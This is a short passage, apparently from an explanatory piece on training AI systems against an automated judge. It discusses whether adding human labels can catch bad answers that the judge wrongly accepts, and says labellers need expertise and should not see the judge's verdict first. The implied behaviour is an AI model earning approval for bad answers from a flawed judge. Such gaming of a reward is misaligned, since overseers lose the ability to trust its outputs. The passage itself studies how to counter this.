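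That calculation assumes that people recognise the bad answers. If people accept them as often as the judge does, the new labels will repeat its mistakes. Labellers therefore need the expertise and time to check claims, and shouldn't see the judge's verdict first. None of these training experiments added fresh human labels during training, so it isn't yet clear how many a developer would need or how often.
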